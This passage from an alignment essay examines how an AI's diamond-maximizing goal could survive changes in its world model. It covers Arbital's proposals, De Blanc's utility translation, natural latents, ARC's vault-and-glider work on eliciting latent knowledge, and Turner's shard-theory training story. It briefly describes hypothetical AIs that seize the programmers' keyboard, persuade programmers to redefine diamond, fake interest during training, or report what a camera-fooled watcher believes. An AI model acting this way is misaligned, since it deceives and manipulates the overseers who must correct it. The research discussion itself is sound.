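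If someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not its author considered them. Arbital concludes that rebinding a goal is partly a decision about values, and that the considerations could become arbitrarily complicated. This complicates the diamond problem, because Yudkowsky chose diamonds to avoid such considerations.

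The two questions have the same structure but different stakes. The designers of a diamond maximizer would probably accept either answer about carbon-14, as long as the agent made crystals that a jeweller would recognize. A wrong answer about which minds matter could be a moral disaster. Arbital suggests separating the borderline cases from the formal problem of how an agent could keep its goal attached to carbon-12 if no other isotope existed. A method that solved only the formal problem would solve most of the diamond problem, but much less of the problem for human values, where borderline cases may be common and important.

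### World models with several levels

Arbital argues that a realistic AI would run into the problem of ontology identification long before it overturned fundamental physics, although AIXI-atomic could give the impression that the problem matters only to an AI that does so.

A realistic agent couldn't model the world atom by atom, because a one-carat diamond alone contains about 10²² atoms. It would need what Arbital calls a multi-level map. The agent would know that an airplane consists of atoms, but would model it using larger parts such as wings. It would think about wing shapes when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when building a reactor.

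Such an agent can change how it represents diamond without learning any new physics. Suppose it first stores a small crystal as a list of atoms and their bonds, then replaces the list with a single, more efficient entry that describes a block of diamond lattice by its size and a few defects. The new entry predicts everything the old list did, but it contains no type-6 objects. If the utility function counts those objects, the crystal's score drops from about 10²² to zero, even though the crystal hasn't changed. The tutorial *ontology identification* makes the general point that an AI's representation of carbon atoms can change over time even when the definition of diamond is perfectly clear.

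A designer could add a rule that gives credit for blocks as well as atoms. The agent might then count the same diamond twice, once as a block and again as atoms whenever it examined part of the block closely. The two levels might also be inconsistent, since a simplified model of a crystal omits some flaws that a detailed one includes. A utility function for a multi-level map has to specify how the levels relate and keep working when the agent adds or drops a level.

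Designers would want a theory of how an agent should assign probabilities when it describes the same thing at several levels in order to write such a function. When Arbital's page appeared, nobody had proposed one, even for an agent with infinite computing power. The page predicts that an AI will find a better way to *compute* with diamonds long before it discovers that diamonds are made of something unexpected. This seems right, because learning systems improve their internal representations all the time, whereas physicists rarely revise their account of matter.

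### Diamonds in Minecraft

AI agents already collect diamonds without facing this problem in *Minecraft*, a video game in which players dig for materials in a world of blocks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature* in April 2025 by Danijar Hafner of Google DeepMind and his colleagues, describes an agent called Dreamer that learned to collect diamonds without watching any human play. It found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in each of ten training runs.

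Dreamer learns its own world model, but its designers do not need to know where that model represents diamonds, because the game keeps a list of what the player is carrying. "Diamond" is one of more than 400 kinds of item that can appear on that list. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the agent receives one point the first time in each episode that it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. A *Minecraft* diamond has no underlying physical structure to discover, so there is no dispute about which isotopes count. If a bug in the game duplicated a diamond, the copy would also count as a diamond.

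The researchers found that the original setup ended the episode as soon as the agent broke the diamond ore, often before the agent had picked up the diamond and earned the point. They were able to remove this faulty rule because the setup was software that people had written and could read. Dreamer is also far from a diamond maximizer, since a second diamond in the same episode earns it nothing. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced a later version that learned to obtain diamonds entirely from recorded play, but the game's item list still determines whether it has succeeded.

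## Proposals for keeping a goal attached to a changing world model

Outside a computer game, an AI's designers have no item list they can check to see how much diamond exists. They need another way to connect a goal to the AI's world model, and the connection must still hold when the model changes. Arbital sketches four approaches, and other researchers have worked out related ideas in more detail.

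### Hypotheses that designers can read

AIXI can use any program as a hypothesis, whether or not people can read it, while AIXI-atomic can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. Arbital proposes finding an intermediate language for hypotheses that can express any computable pattern of sensor data but always keeps a form that designers understand.

Its example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly influence which others from one moment to the next. One arrow might run from "there is a diamond on the table" to "light reaches the lens", and another from there to the webcam's pixels. A designer can start at the pixels, whose meaning is known, and follow the arrows back to the pixels' causes, but can't do this with an arbitrary program because it has no such arrows.

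The weakness is that a network can also imitate a computer. If the easiest way for it to predict the webcam is to simulate some other program, the arrows will connect the parts of the simulated computer, and the diamond will be as hard to find as before. The hope expressed on Arbital is that a richer language, with objects, causes and categories built in, would prevent this. The simplest successful hypothesis might then already contain diamond as a category, say number 803,844 on a list that designers know how to read. Nobody has produced such a language, and the developers of today's neural networks do not choose how a network stores what it learns.

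Someone would still have to work out that category 803,844 is diamond. Programmers could read through the list, but they might have to do so again after every large change in the model. This could be practical for a limited AI whose algorithms are well understood and whose representation changes slowly. Arbital lists ontology identification among the problems that designers of such an AI are more likely to avoid.

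### A description to search for

Programmers could also write a second program that looks for diamond in the model, and rerun it whenever the model changes. Arbital suggests having this program search by structure for things made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third. Each would share members of the first kind with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. In ordinary carbon, the three kinds are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the description does not name them, so the program could find carbon in a model that uses unfamiliar labels.

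Deciding how much to put in the description is hard. "Things bonded to four similar things" is too loose, because silicon and germanium crystals have the same tetrahedral pattern. Specifying the numbers of electrons, protons and neutrons rules those out, but it also ties the search to a model that represents these particles as separate countable things. If the AI starts to store a crystal as a single block of lattice, the search will find nothing. The programmers have to guess in advance how the AI might represent carbon, and the method fails if the AI uses a representation they didn't anticipate.

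Arbital proposes a modest experiment on this problem. An agent would learn its own model of a simple environment in a readable form, such as a small Bayesian network. Its goal would concern something only indirectly connected to its sensors, such as the cause of the cause of its sensor data. A separate program would find that thing in the learned model, and the agent would act on what the program found. Researchers could then give the agent information that forced it to revise the model, and see whether it still pursued the same thing. A harder version would use environments where what the program found depended on chance differences in how the learning began.

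### Causes of labelled pictures

A third way to identify diamonds is to show the AI pictures labelled "diamond" and define diamonds as whatever caused the pictures. The designers would not need a theory of matter, since the definition covers whatever the stones in the pictures turn out to be made of. People come to refer to diamonds in a similar way.

But every picture has many causes. A photograph of a diamond depends on the stone, but also on the lamp, the camera and the jeweller who paid for it. If every labelled picture comes from the same catalogue, the catalogue's publisher is also a cause of them all. The designers can vary the pictures so that they no longer share the accidental causes the designers have noticed, but an AI that knows more than they do may find others.

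Arbital also describes a worry that it credits to Paul Christiano. An AI might become advanced enough to reason about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. One of them could predictably decide to run a great many simulations of AIs that receive exactly the same pictures. Our AI could not tell whether it was one of the simulated copies. It might then conclude that the most probable cause of its pictures was something inside the distant superintelligence's computer, and the superintelligence could choose what that something was. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that when an agent's goal is defined as "the most probable cause of these pictures", others can change the goal by changing what is probable.

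### Asking the programmers

Both searching for a description and looking for causes can turn up more than one candidate. An agent could weight each candidate by its probability, but it may then pursue an unlikely one because it is easier to satisfy. Suppose the agent gives a 90 percent probability to "diamond" meaning the stones and 10 percent to its meaning pictures of them, and it can make a million pictures with the resources needed for one stone. A stone is worth 0.9 in expectation and the million pictures are worth 100,000, so the agent makes pictures. Arbital recommends that the AI ask its programmers instead, especially when the candidates call for different plans.

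The AI now has to know who its programmers are, which adds another goal-relevant term to a changing world model. If the designers defined programmers as certain arrangements of carbon atoms, the AI may report after a discovery in physics that "all I can find in this universe are quantum fields". They could instead define programmers through the AI's senses, as whoever types at a particular keyboard, but then the AI can satisfy the definition by taking over the keyboard. A structural description may work better for programmers than for diamond, because programmers have the unusual property of being the agents that caused the AI's code to exist, and the AI can search for that property.

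The AI must also have no reason to influence its programmers' answer about what counts as diamond. A diamond maximizer that could persuade them to count graphite would score far higher for the same effort. Arbital suggests that the agent should treat the meaning of its goal as a fact about the past, which its later actions cannot change, but leaves open how to build such an agent.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

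An agent could translate its old goal into the terms of its new model instead of identifying diamond again in each model. In 2011, De Blanc worked out a method for doing this with models simple enough to write out in full.

Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

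De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to every new state a probability distribution over old states. If the old utility function is U, then a new state's utility is the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it. He also looks for a map back, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let either model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one could translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The best pair of maps makes all such predictions as accurate as possible, so it minimizes

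Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the states. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are the same. (The formula as printed multiplies the sensor tables by one map too many, so that the tables no longer have matching sizes. The version above follows the explanation that precedes it.)

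For example, consider an agent that watches a tray through a camera. In its old model, the tray is either empty or holds a diamond, and the diamond is worth 1. The agent can clear the tray or fill it, which removes whatever is there and puts in a new diamond. The camera reports "bright" 90 percent of the time when there is a diamond and 10 percent of the time when the tray is empty. Then the agent learns about isotopes. In its new model, a diamond is either light or heavy, and the two kinds look the same to the camera. Filling the tray produces either kind with equal probability.

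| New state | Chance of "bright" | Old state assigned by φ | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10% | Empty | 0 |
| Light diamond | 90% | Diamond | 1 |
| Heavy diamond | 90% | Diamond | 1 |

The map back sends "empty" to "empty" and "diamond" half to light and half to heavy. With these maps, each model reproduces the other's predictions exactly, so the total mismatch is zero. Suppose φ instead treated a heavy diamond as an empty tray. The old model would then predict that the camera reports "bright" only 10 percent of the time for a heavy diamond, which adds about 2.5 bits of mismatch. Filling the tray would also appear to fail half the time, which adds 1 bit for each of the two old states. The total would be about 4.5 bits, so minimizing mismatch favors counting heavy diamonds as diamonds, which is the kind of result that utility rebinding, as described on Arbital, is meant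 to produce.

De Blanc tested his criterion on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. His program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It got stuck at several different solutions, but the best of ten runs gave the right-hand end of the new corridor a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as common sense would suggest. The middle position matched the two inner positions of the old corridor about equally. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right, the translation would therefore have given the middle of the new corridor a utility of about 0.5, a partial preference that was not in the original goal.

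A more serious weakness appears if we change the label "heavy diamond" in the tray example to "glass imitation" and leave every number the same. De Blanc requires that labels make no difference, so the method returns the same map and gives glass a utility of 1. If the old model had included a scratch test that diamonds pass and glass fails, counting glass as diamond would cause a mismatch. The translation can only preserve distinctions that the old model could already express. This does little harm with isotopes, but an AI that learns to make perfect fakes would be learning a distinction between diamonds and fakes that its old goal lacks.

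De Blanc called his method ad hoc and did not expect it to be computable for large models. The method assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and that both models are lists of states someone can inspect. He hoped mainly to get others to work on the problem, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Concepts that different minds would share

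Translation would be much easier if the old and new models shared some concepts. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form because the structure of the world favours it. If diamond is one, an AI should keep some version of it as its model of physics changes, and designers should be able to recognize it. Turner's shard-theory proposal also relies on this idea.

There is some evidence for natural abstractions. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they hear it. Researchers also find concepts that people recognize inside neural networks, and can sometimes join parts of separately trained networks together. None of this guarantees that any particular concept will carry over. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two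 theories can make all the same predictions yet have entirely different internal structures.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when such a guarantee is possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains those parts with hidden variables of their own, called latents. Alice wants a latent that Bob's latents will determine, whatever model he happens to use. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

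- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ have nothing more to reveal about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature very precisely. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one portion by examining the other.

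By the theorem, if Bob's latents also satisfy mediation and Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latents determine Alice's. Bob's latents must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, because otherwise the two parts would still carry information about each other given those latents. Alice's latent can be read off from either part, so it is something the parts have in common, and Bob's latents must therefore contain it.

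Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ alone. The redundancy condition consists of these two requirements.

The theorem allows for conditions that hold only approximately, as they do in real cases. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias, flip it 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and record which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch almost always gives the same answer, so seeing it leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the recorded side. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias instead would leave at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess.

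A diamond plausibly has a natural latent of this kind. If a large crystal is divided into two separated regions, either region is enough to determine the type, spacing and orientation of the lattice. Once these properties are known, the small vibrations in one region provide little information about the vibrations in the other. If a physicist replaces atoms with quarks, the new theory will still contain the lattice, provided it makes the same predictions about the two regions and explains how they are related. Even AIXI-atomic's giant computer would have to store the lattice if that hypothesis met the theorem's conditions.

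This result leaves considerable gaps for a designer who wants to use it. Natural latents do not always exist. Two variables have an exact one only if some fixed relation holds between them and they are otherwise independent. The theorem also shows that Bob's latents contain the information, but not where it is stored or how hard it would be to extract. Graphite and glass may have natural latents too, so designers would still have to work out which one is diamond. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that matching words to latents remains to be done.

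The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to accept when Bob is a superintelligence, because we would expect it to predict many things about crystals better than we do. Their predictions only have to agree on the two observables Alice chooses, so she can be cautious and perhaps choose coarse measurements that people already predict well. But a goal based on such measurements may also be easier to satisfy with something other than diamond that gives the same results.

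An older version of the theory allowed stochastic natural latents, where each part of the world carries all the available information about the latent but need not determine its value. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that these are easier to look for in data, because researchers can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. However, their translation guarantee is less satisfying. In the post that announced *Natural Latents*, the two researchers said they had proved that wherever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one, whose value each part does determine, exists too. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw.

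In August 2026 Lorell presented a new proof, developed with the help of language models and checked by computer. It shows that the stricter latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. If the stochastic latent has an error of 0.01 bits, the bound for the stricter one is nearly 18 bits, which is too loose to be useful in most applications. Other contributors soon brought the factor down to 96, and Lorell's tests suggest that the true figure is near 2. The proof repairs part of the theory's foundations but does little to help researchers locate the concept of diamond in a neural network.

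### A diamond in a vault, and a glider on a grid

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, works on a less demanding problem called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is to get an AI to report what it knows. In the best-known example, an AI runs the security system of a vault with a diamond inside, and people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The camera would show nothing wrong, but the AI, which predicts in detail what will happen in the vault, might know that the diamond was gone.

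An AI trained to answer questions about the diamond in cases where people know the answer could learn to report either what is in the vault or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both habits would do equally well in training, because the answers differ only when the camera has fooled everyone, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer.

An AI could answer every question about the vault truthfully, as ELK requires, and still be indifferent to whether the diamond is stolen. People could use its answers to reject bad plans, which would be valuable, but they would not have built a diamond maximizer.

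ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, written by Christiano in December 2022, sets out one approach using a simple world. The Game of Life is an endless grid of cells that are alive or dead, and fixed rules determine each step from the one before. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The example's hypothetical scientists know none of this and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001 percent of steps, but this happens 100 times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider.

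The scientists train a model that predicts the readings well. The model works by filling a large grid at random and running the rules. To find gliders inside it, they look for an argument that explains why the sensor pattern is so common in the model's output. Treating all the cells as independent predicts no connection between the sensors. A better argument is that the five cells of a glider appear by chance with probability about 0.004 percent at any given place, that the squares ahead are probably empty, and that the glider will then cross A and, 100 steps later, B. To tell whether a new case involved a glider, the scientists check whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear, as that argument describes.

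A complete argument might also mention rarer causes, such as an "acorn", a small pattern that grows and could in principle set off both sensors. To handle these, ARC requires an argument to account only for nearly all of the connection in the training data, say 99.9 percent. If any argument can do that and still leave the new case unexplained, the scientists treat the case as suspicious. An argument that omits acorns still explains nearly all of the connection, so the scientists flag a pattern that an acorn caused. They should also flag a thief's photograph in the vault, because people can explain, without mentioning photographs, why the camera usually shows a diamond.

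The scientists do not have to follow the argument. When a reader asked whether the scientists needed to know the rules of the game, Christiano replied that they need to know how their own model works. They still face the unknown representation gap, but the method is meant to work without closing it.

If the training data contained only gliders that arose by chance, the argument would not cover gliders from a "glider gun", a machine that sends them out one after another. ARC wants to identify the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, which is the glider crossing A, and ignore where the glider came from. The same approach could identify the stone, rather than the jeweller, as the cause of a set of diamond pictures. A second problem is that every new case has some rare feature. An argument that needlessly assumes the feature is absent will exclude the case, so everything will look suspicious.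 ARC had ideas for both problems but was unsure they would work.

ARC considers the strawberry task in the same work. It thinks its approach should be able to tell whether an AI's plan would put a real strawberry on a plate, even if the plan were as complicated as a military campaign to protect the last strawberry in existence. Its standard counts a strawberry that a robot picks in a field as real, but excludes an atom-for-atom copy because the copying machine, rather than the usual biology, explains why the copy's colour, taste and seeds occur together. It also excludes a berry from a plant grown from a synthetic genome. Christiano first thought this was a bug but came to think it correct, since a person who asks an AI for transport does not want to be killed and replaced with a perfect copy at the destination.

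That standard suits a vault, where people want the diamond that was there yesterday, but it suits Yudkowsky's two tasks much less well. His strawberries are supposed to come from new biotechnology, and ARC says that defining "identical down to the cellular level" in its terms would be possible but more complicated. A diamond maximizer would make nearly all of its diamond by new methods. If its designers had used mined stones to specify what counts as diamond, it might reject the diamond made in its own factories.

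A wider definition would have to settle which unfamiliar cases count, and it is unclear where that information would come from. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises this puzzle for any method that could safely extend human concepts from a narrow set of factual questions to every case. The answers would have to agree with what people value, yet nobody put those values into the data. One response in the discussion was that the method need not cover every case. It could return "ambiguous" when, for example, a machine takes a diamond apart and puts it back together, and a planner could choose only plans that receive a clear yes. This seems reasonable for guarding a vault. A maximizer limited to clear cases would make less diamond than it could, but few people would object to the loss.

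### Is the problem an artifact of the example?

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the problem was worth posing in this form, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say which part of it is diamond. The commenter argued that nobody expects to specify human values that way, and that it looked like a dead end for diamonds too. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection.

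The alternative is to specify the goal indirectly. An AI has to learn from its senses what a word like "programmer" refers to before it understands the world. The process that taught it the word should keep working when its model of physics changes. Its beliefs about what programmers are would adjust along with its other beliefs, and would help it choose between physical theories, because a theory in which programmers could not exist would be implausible.

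Giving the AI the goal of making more of whatever "diamond" refers to is a good reply to AIXI-atomic, whose goal fails because the designers wrote a mistaken theory of matter into it. This closes most of the unknown substrate gap, because finding out what diamonds are made of changes the AI's methods but not its goal.

But an AI can know what "diamond" refers to, and keep that knowledge up to date, without pursuing diamonds. To make the goal depend on the AI's belief about the word, designers must either find where a neural network represents that belief and connect it to whatever selects the AI's actions, or rely on training to make the connection. The unknown representation gap therefore remains, but it now concerns the AI's belief about what the word means instead of its concept of a carbon atom.

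Soares similarly thinks of Wentworth's research that identifying an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in its ontology would be only "step one" in directing its motivations at one of those concepts. He doubts that natural abstractions will achieve even that, though he praises the work for attacking the right problem. He is more critical of ELK. In an imagined conversation with one of its supporters, he compares it to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. The scans might explain vision well up to the primates, then fail when one species invents language and abstract mathematics. Soares argues that if the system that reads the AI's knowledge became capable enough to keep up, people would need a way to be sure that this system was reporting honestly.

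After calling the diamond problem an artifact, the commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world does seem to be a real problem, and objects only that ontology identification is a strange way to describe or attack it. The commenter also reports that people at MIRI, when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification than the one on the page, and that none of them appeared to have published it.

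## The shard-theory route: training an agent to make diamonds without defining them

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner describes how rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds during training might connect its knowledge of diamonds to its actions. No one would have to find the concept of diamond inside the network or write down what counts as a diamond.

His account uses shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University. David Udell describes it in *Shard Theory* as a research programme on how a reinforcement learner's values depend on the pattern of its past rewards. It began partly as a theory of people, and CHAI traces it to neuroscience research on reinforcement and on how the brain predicts its inputs. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts, such as Turner's desire for pretzels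 when a bag is nearby. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asked whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. Shard theorists expect something closer to the mishmash, at least at first.

One reader of Turner's essay wrote this picture as a formula, in which shards push for actions and their pushes add up:

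P(action | o) = softmax(Σᵢ aᵢ(o) × fᵢ(o))

Here o is what the agent observes, aᵢ(o) is how active shard i is in that situation, from 0 to 1, and fᵢ(o) lists how strongly the shard pushes for each action. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities by raising e to each total and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, a robot facing a wall might have a shard that pushes for turning round with strength 2. If there is a diamond in front of the wall and a diamond shard pushes for going forward with strength 3, the robot goes forward about 73 percent of the time. With no diamond in view, the diamond shard is inactive and the robot goes forward about 12 percent of the time.

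### Many diamonds instead of the most diamonds

Turner's agent may care about things besides making many diamonds. By the end of his story, it also values power, games, reward and, weakly, human approval. Even its interest in diamonds has several parts, since it likes acquiring, producing, seeing and being near them. He compares it to an AI that really helps people but also has other goals and does not perfectly maximize human values.

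Turner's December 2022 essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, explains why he considers a pure maximizer "anti-natural". Nobody has observed a general intelligence that cares about only one thing, and nobody knows how to make one. Humans learn partly from reward circuits in the brain, yet they come to care about family, art and sex, and not about any simple function of those circuits' output. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not trying to secure a future reward. Turner also thinks that useful means tend to become ends. If gaining power helps an agent in thousands of training tasks, the agent will probably start to want power for its own sake, so even an agent trained only with diamonds would end up with a second goal.

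Turner gives good reasons to expect ordinary reward training to produce a mixture of values. They don't show that a single-goal agent is impossible, and Yudkowsky never predicted that training would produce one. He asked what program would be a diamond maximizer, and Turner's reasons don't answer that question.

Turner argues that an agent with a mixture of goals sacrifices less of each than one might think, because the same work can serve several goals. A shopper who wants apples and bananas makes one trip and pays for fuel once. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds and games has to secure its territory only once. The goals still compete when the agent must decide whether a tonne of carbon becomes diamond or computer hardware. Turner would be satisfied with half of an astronomical quantity of diamond, though losing the other half would matter a great deal to Yudkowsky's maximizer.

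### From a concept to a shard

Turner made up the details of his training story to have something concrete to examine. He thought that AGI was more likely to come from language models, but was more comfortable reasoning about reinforcement learning. The early training has three parts:

1. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data without labels from people, which is called self-supervised learning. The data include more diamonds than usual. Turner expects the resulting world model to contain a concept of diamond.
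2. The network learns to control a robot by imitating people, first in simulation and then in the real world. In some of the recordings, people walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. Trainers reward the robot when it goes near a diamond.

Because the robot imitates people who walk towards diamonds, the trainers have something to reward from the start and don't have to wait for it to find a diamond by chance. But it might be responding to the diamond itself or to the sparkle, or it might have picked up a habit of walking to the middle of the room. The rewards are supposed to determine which of these guides its behaviour.

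The training procedure collects a batch of attempts and adjusts the network to make the rewarded actions more likely. Turner expects the adjustment to use concepts the network already has. Linking "diamond in view" to "move forward" takes a fairly small change if both already exist, but a rule about something the network doesn't represent would have to be built from scratch. He supports this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically which behaviours are easiest to alter through small changes to a network's weights. A network tends to learn a new behaviour fastest when it resembles what the network has already learned.

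The robot probably already has concepts of "gem" and "shiny object" too, so Turner's trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or a small object, and penalize the robot for approaching any of them. They also show it an empty scene, where they neither reward nor penalize it.

A very simple robot shows how the contrast cases help. Its tendency to approach is a sum of weights, one for each rule that applies to the scene. For rule k, the average change in weight is proportional to

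Δwₖ = Σₛ r(s) × p(s) × (1 − p(s)) × xₖ(s)

The sum runs over the scenes s in the batch. Here r(s) is the reward for approaching (+1 or −1), p(s) is the probability that the robot approaches, and xₖ(s) is 1 if rule k applies and 0 otherwise. If the robot starts out approaching half the time in every scene, p(1 − p) is the same for all scenes, so each rule's change depends only on the total reward in the scenes where it applies. The table assumes that the diamond and the sapphire are small and shiny, and that the white object is large.

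| Rule | Diamond scene only | Every scene once | Diamond four times, others once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach diamonds | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Approach gems | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Approach shiny things | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Approach small things | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Approach any object | +1 | −3 | 0 |

Training on diamonds alone strengthens all five rules equally. Adding the contrast cases puts the diamond rule ahead, but the effect depends on how often each scene appears. If every scene appears once, the five changes add up to −4 for a diamond, so the robot at first becomes more reluctant to approach anything, including diamonds. Showing the diamond more often prevents this, but it also strengthens "approach gems" three-quarters as much as "approach diamonds". Later batches should weaken the gem rule, because once the robot almost always approaches the diamond, that scene adds little to the update, while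 approaching sapphires still lowers its reward.

Turner accepts that several shards may form in this way, as long as the diamond shard is the most powerful. An accidental reward might create a rule such as "near a wall, turn around", which he considers harmless if this happens rarely. He suggests that trainers look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, then change the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the rest. Charles Foster, who commented on a draft, proposed putting a label reading "diamond" under the stone to activate the concept more strongly. The trainers would then need to put the same label under some sapphires, or the robot could learn to approach labels.

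All of this happens early, over perhaps 50 to 1,000 trials, before the robot knows anyone is training it. It therefore can't fake an interest in diamonds, and each update changes its real inclinations. Turner considers this the most testable part of his story, because researchers can study the early training of models far weaker than an AGI.

So far, nobody has rewarded the robot for *making* a diamond. John Wentworth, who co-wrote the work on natural latents, pointed out that the training might produce an agent that wants to be near diamonds but never thinks of creating any. It might even dislike distant diamonds. He proposed rewarding it for increasing the number of diamonds instead. Turner agreed that trainers could add diamond synthesis to the tasks, but expected that an agent that wanted to acquire diamonds would start making them anyway. He himself would like to see a Dyson swarm, a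 vast array of solar collectors around a star, although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one. Wentworth's change still seems worth making, since it rewards what the trainers want and takes little extra work.

### A concept the trainers do not have to specify

Turner's first way around ontology identification is to use the network's own concept of diamond. Unlike AIXI-atomic's programmers, Turner's trainers don't write a theory of matter into the goal. They also don't have to find the concept in the network, because training adjusts whatever was active when the robot earned its reward.

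This approach assumes that the network has a concept of diamond close to ours. Turner relies on natural abstractions to support this assumption, and adds that the people in the imitation data act on the human concept, so training on that data also encourages the network to learn it. One commenter thought Turner greatly overestimated how natural the concept was.

He also assumes that the rewards reinforce this concept and not a similar one. Wentworth considered this the story's most serious flaw, because trainers make mistakes. He thought missed rewards would do little harm. If trainers reward the robot 99 percent of the time for cut diamonds and 90 percent for uncut ones, it may come to prefer cut stones. The dangerous mistake is to reward it for approaching a convincing fake. A concept covering both real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people may be just as natural as "diamond",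 since jewellers use both in similar ways. Every fake that fools the trainers strengthens a shard based on this broader concept.

How much harm this does depends on how shards compete. Suppose the two concepts lead to different actions in only ten of 1,000 trials, each time because the trainers mistook a fake for a diamond. If every correct prediction adds the same amount to a shard's strength, the broader shard finishes about 1 percent ahead, 1,000 points to 990. Wentworth expected something closer to exponential growth. If each correct prediction doubled a shard's strength, the broader one would finish 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times stronger. Fakes that the trainers caught and penalized would favor the narrower shard, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they catch more fakes than they miss. Wentworth later said that the exponential form was not essential to his objection, and that long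 training on varied data could have the same effect.

Pope thought the network would more likely memorize its trainers' mistakes than work out how they made them, and that the agent would end up with many shards representing slightly different ideas of a diamond. Wentworth answered that the agent could pick up any simple pattern in the errors without modelling the whole labelling process. He also doubted that having many shards would add much safety, because a plan that exploits one imperfect concept may also exploit many similar ones.

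The trainers can easily test every stone in a laboratory before showing it to the robot. This wouldn't help if the robot couldn't tell a perfect fake from a real diamond through its camera, because the same concept would be active in both cases. In his reply to Wentworth, Turner expected other rewards, including rewards for collecting diamonds in video games and text adventures, to favour the diamond shard over the broader one. But a diamond in a video game contains no carbon, so rewarding the agent for collecting it would strengthen a concept that includes pictures of diamonds, possibly at the expense of the one the trainers want. Another commenter made the related point that agents that learn mainly in simulation might never come to value diamonds in the real world.

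### Typical diamonds instead of a definition

The more strongly the network registers "diamond nearby", the more strongly the shard pushes the robot to approach. Turner infers that the agent will steer toward typical diamonds, and that nobody has to specify the purity or molecular arrangement a diamond must have. This deals well with isotopes, because an agent that wants more stones like the ones it knows can make them without deciding whether carbon-13 counts as carbon.

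Turner also argues that such an approach must be possible, because some people come to value diamonds without a precise definition of them. Their brains have no built-in test for carbon bonds, and their reward circuits did not identify every diamond correctly while they were learning. This is an effective reply to the claim that a mind needs a formal definition of diamonds to value them.

However, people mostly choose among stones that already exist, while an agent that makes diamond in bulk has to choose what to make. Cases that rarely matter to a jeweller may therefore make up nearly all of its output. Some buyers of engagement rings won't accept a laboratory-grown diamond, even though it is chemically diamond, and an agent with their preferences would not want any diamond it could manufacture. Pope expected an agent trained by people to prefer nicely cut, shiny stones to giant slabs. A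 planet covered in cut gems would succeed by Turner's standard, but would be a poor way to maximize the carbon bonds in Yudkowsky's formula.

Turner's inference also requires that the most typical diamonds activate the concept most strongly, which may be false. A concept formed from cut stones under bright lights might respond more strongly to something larger and more brilliant than any real diamond. The agent would then drift away from typical diamonds as it got better at making new things, unless another part of its thinking prevented this.

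### No evaluator for a superintelligence to fool

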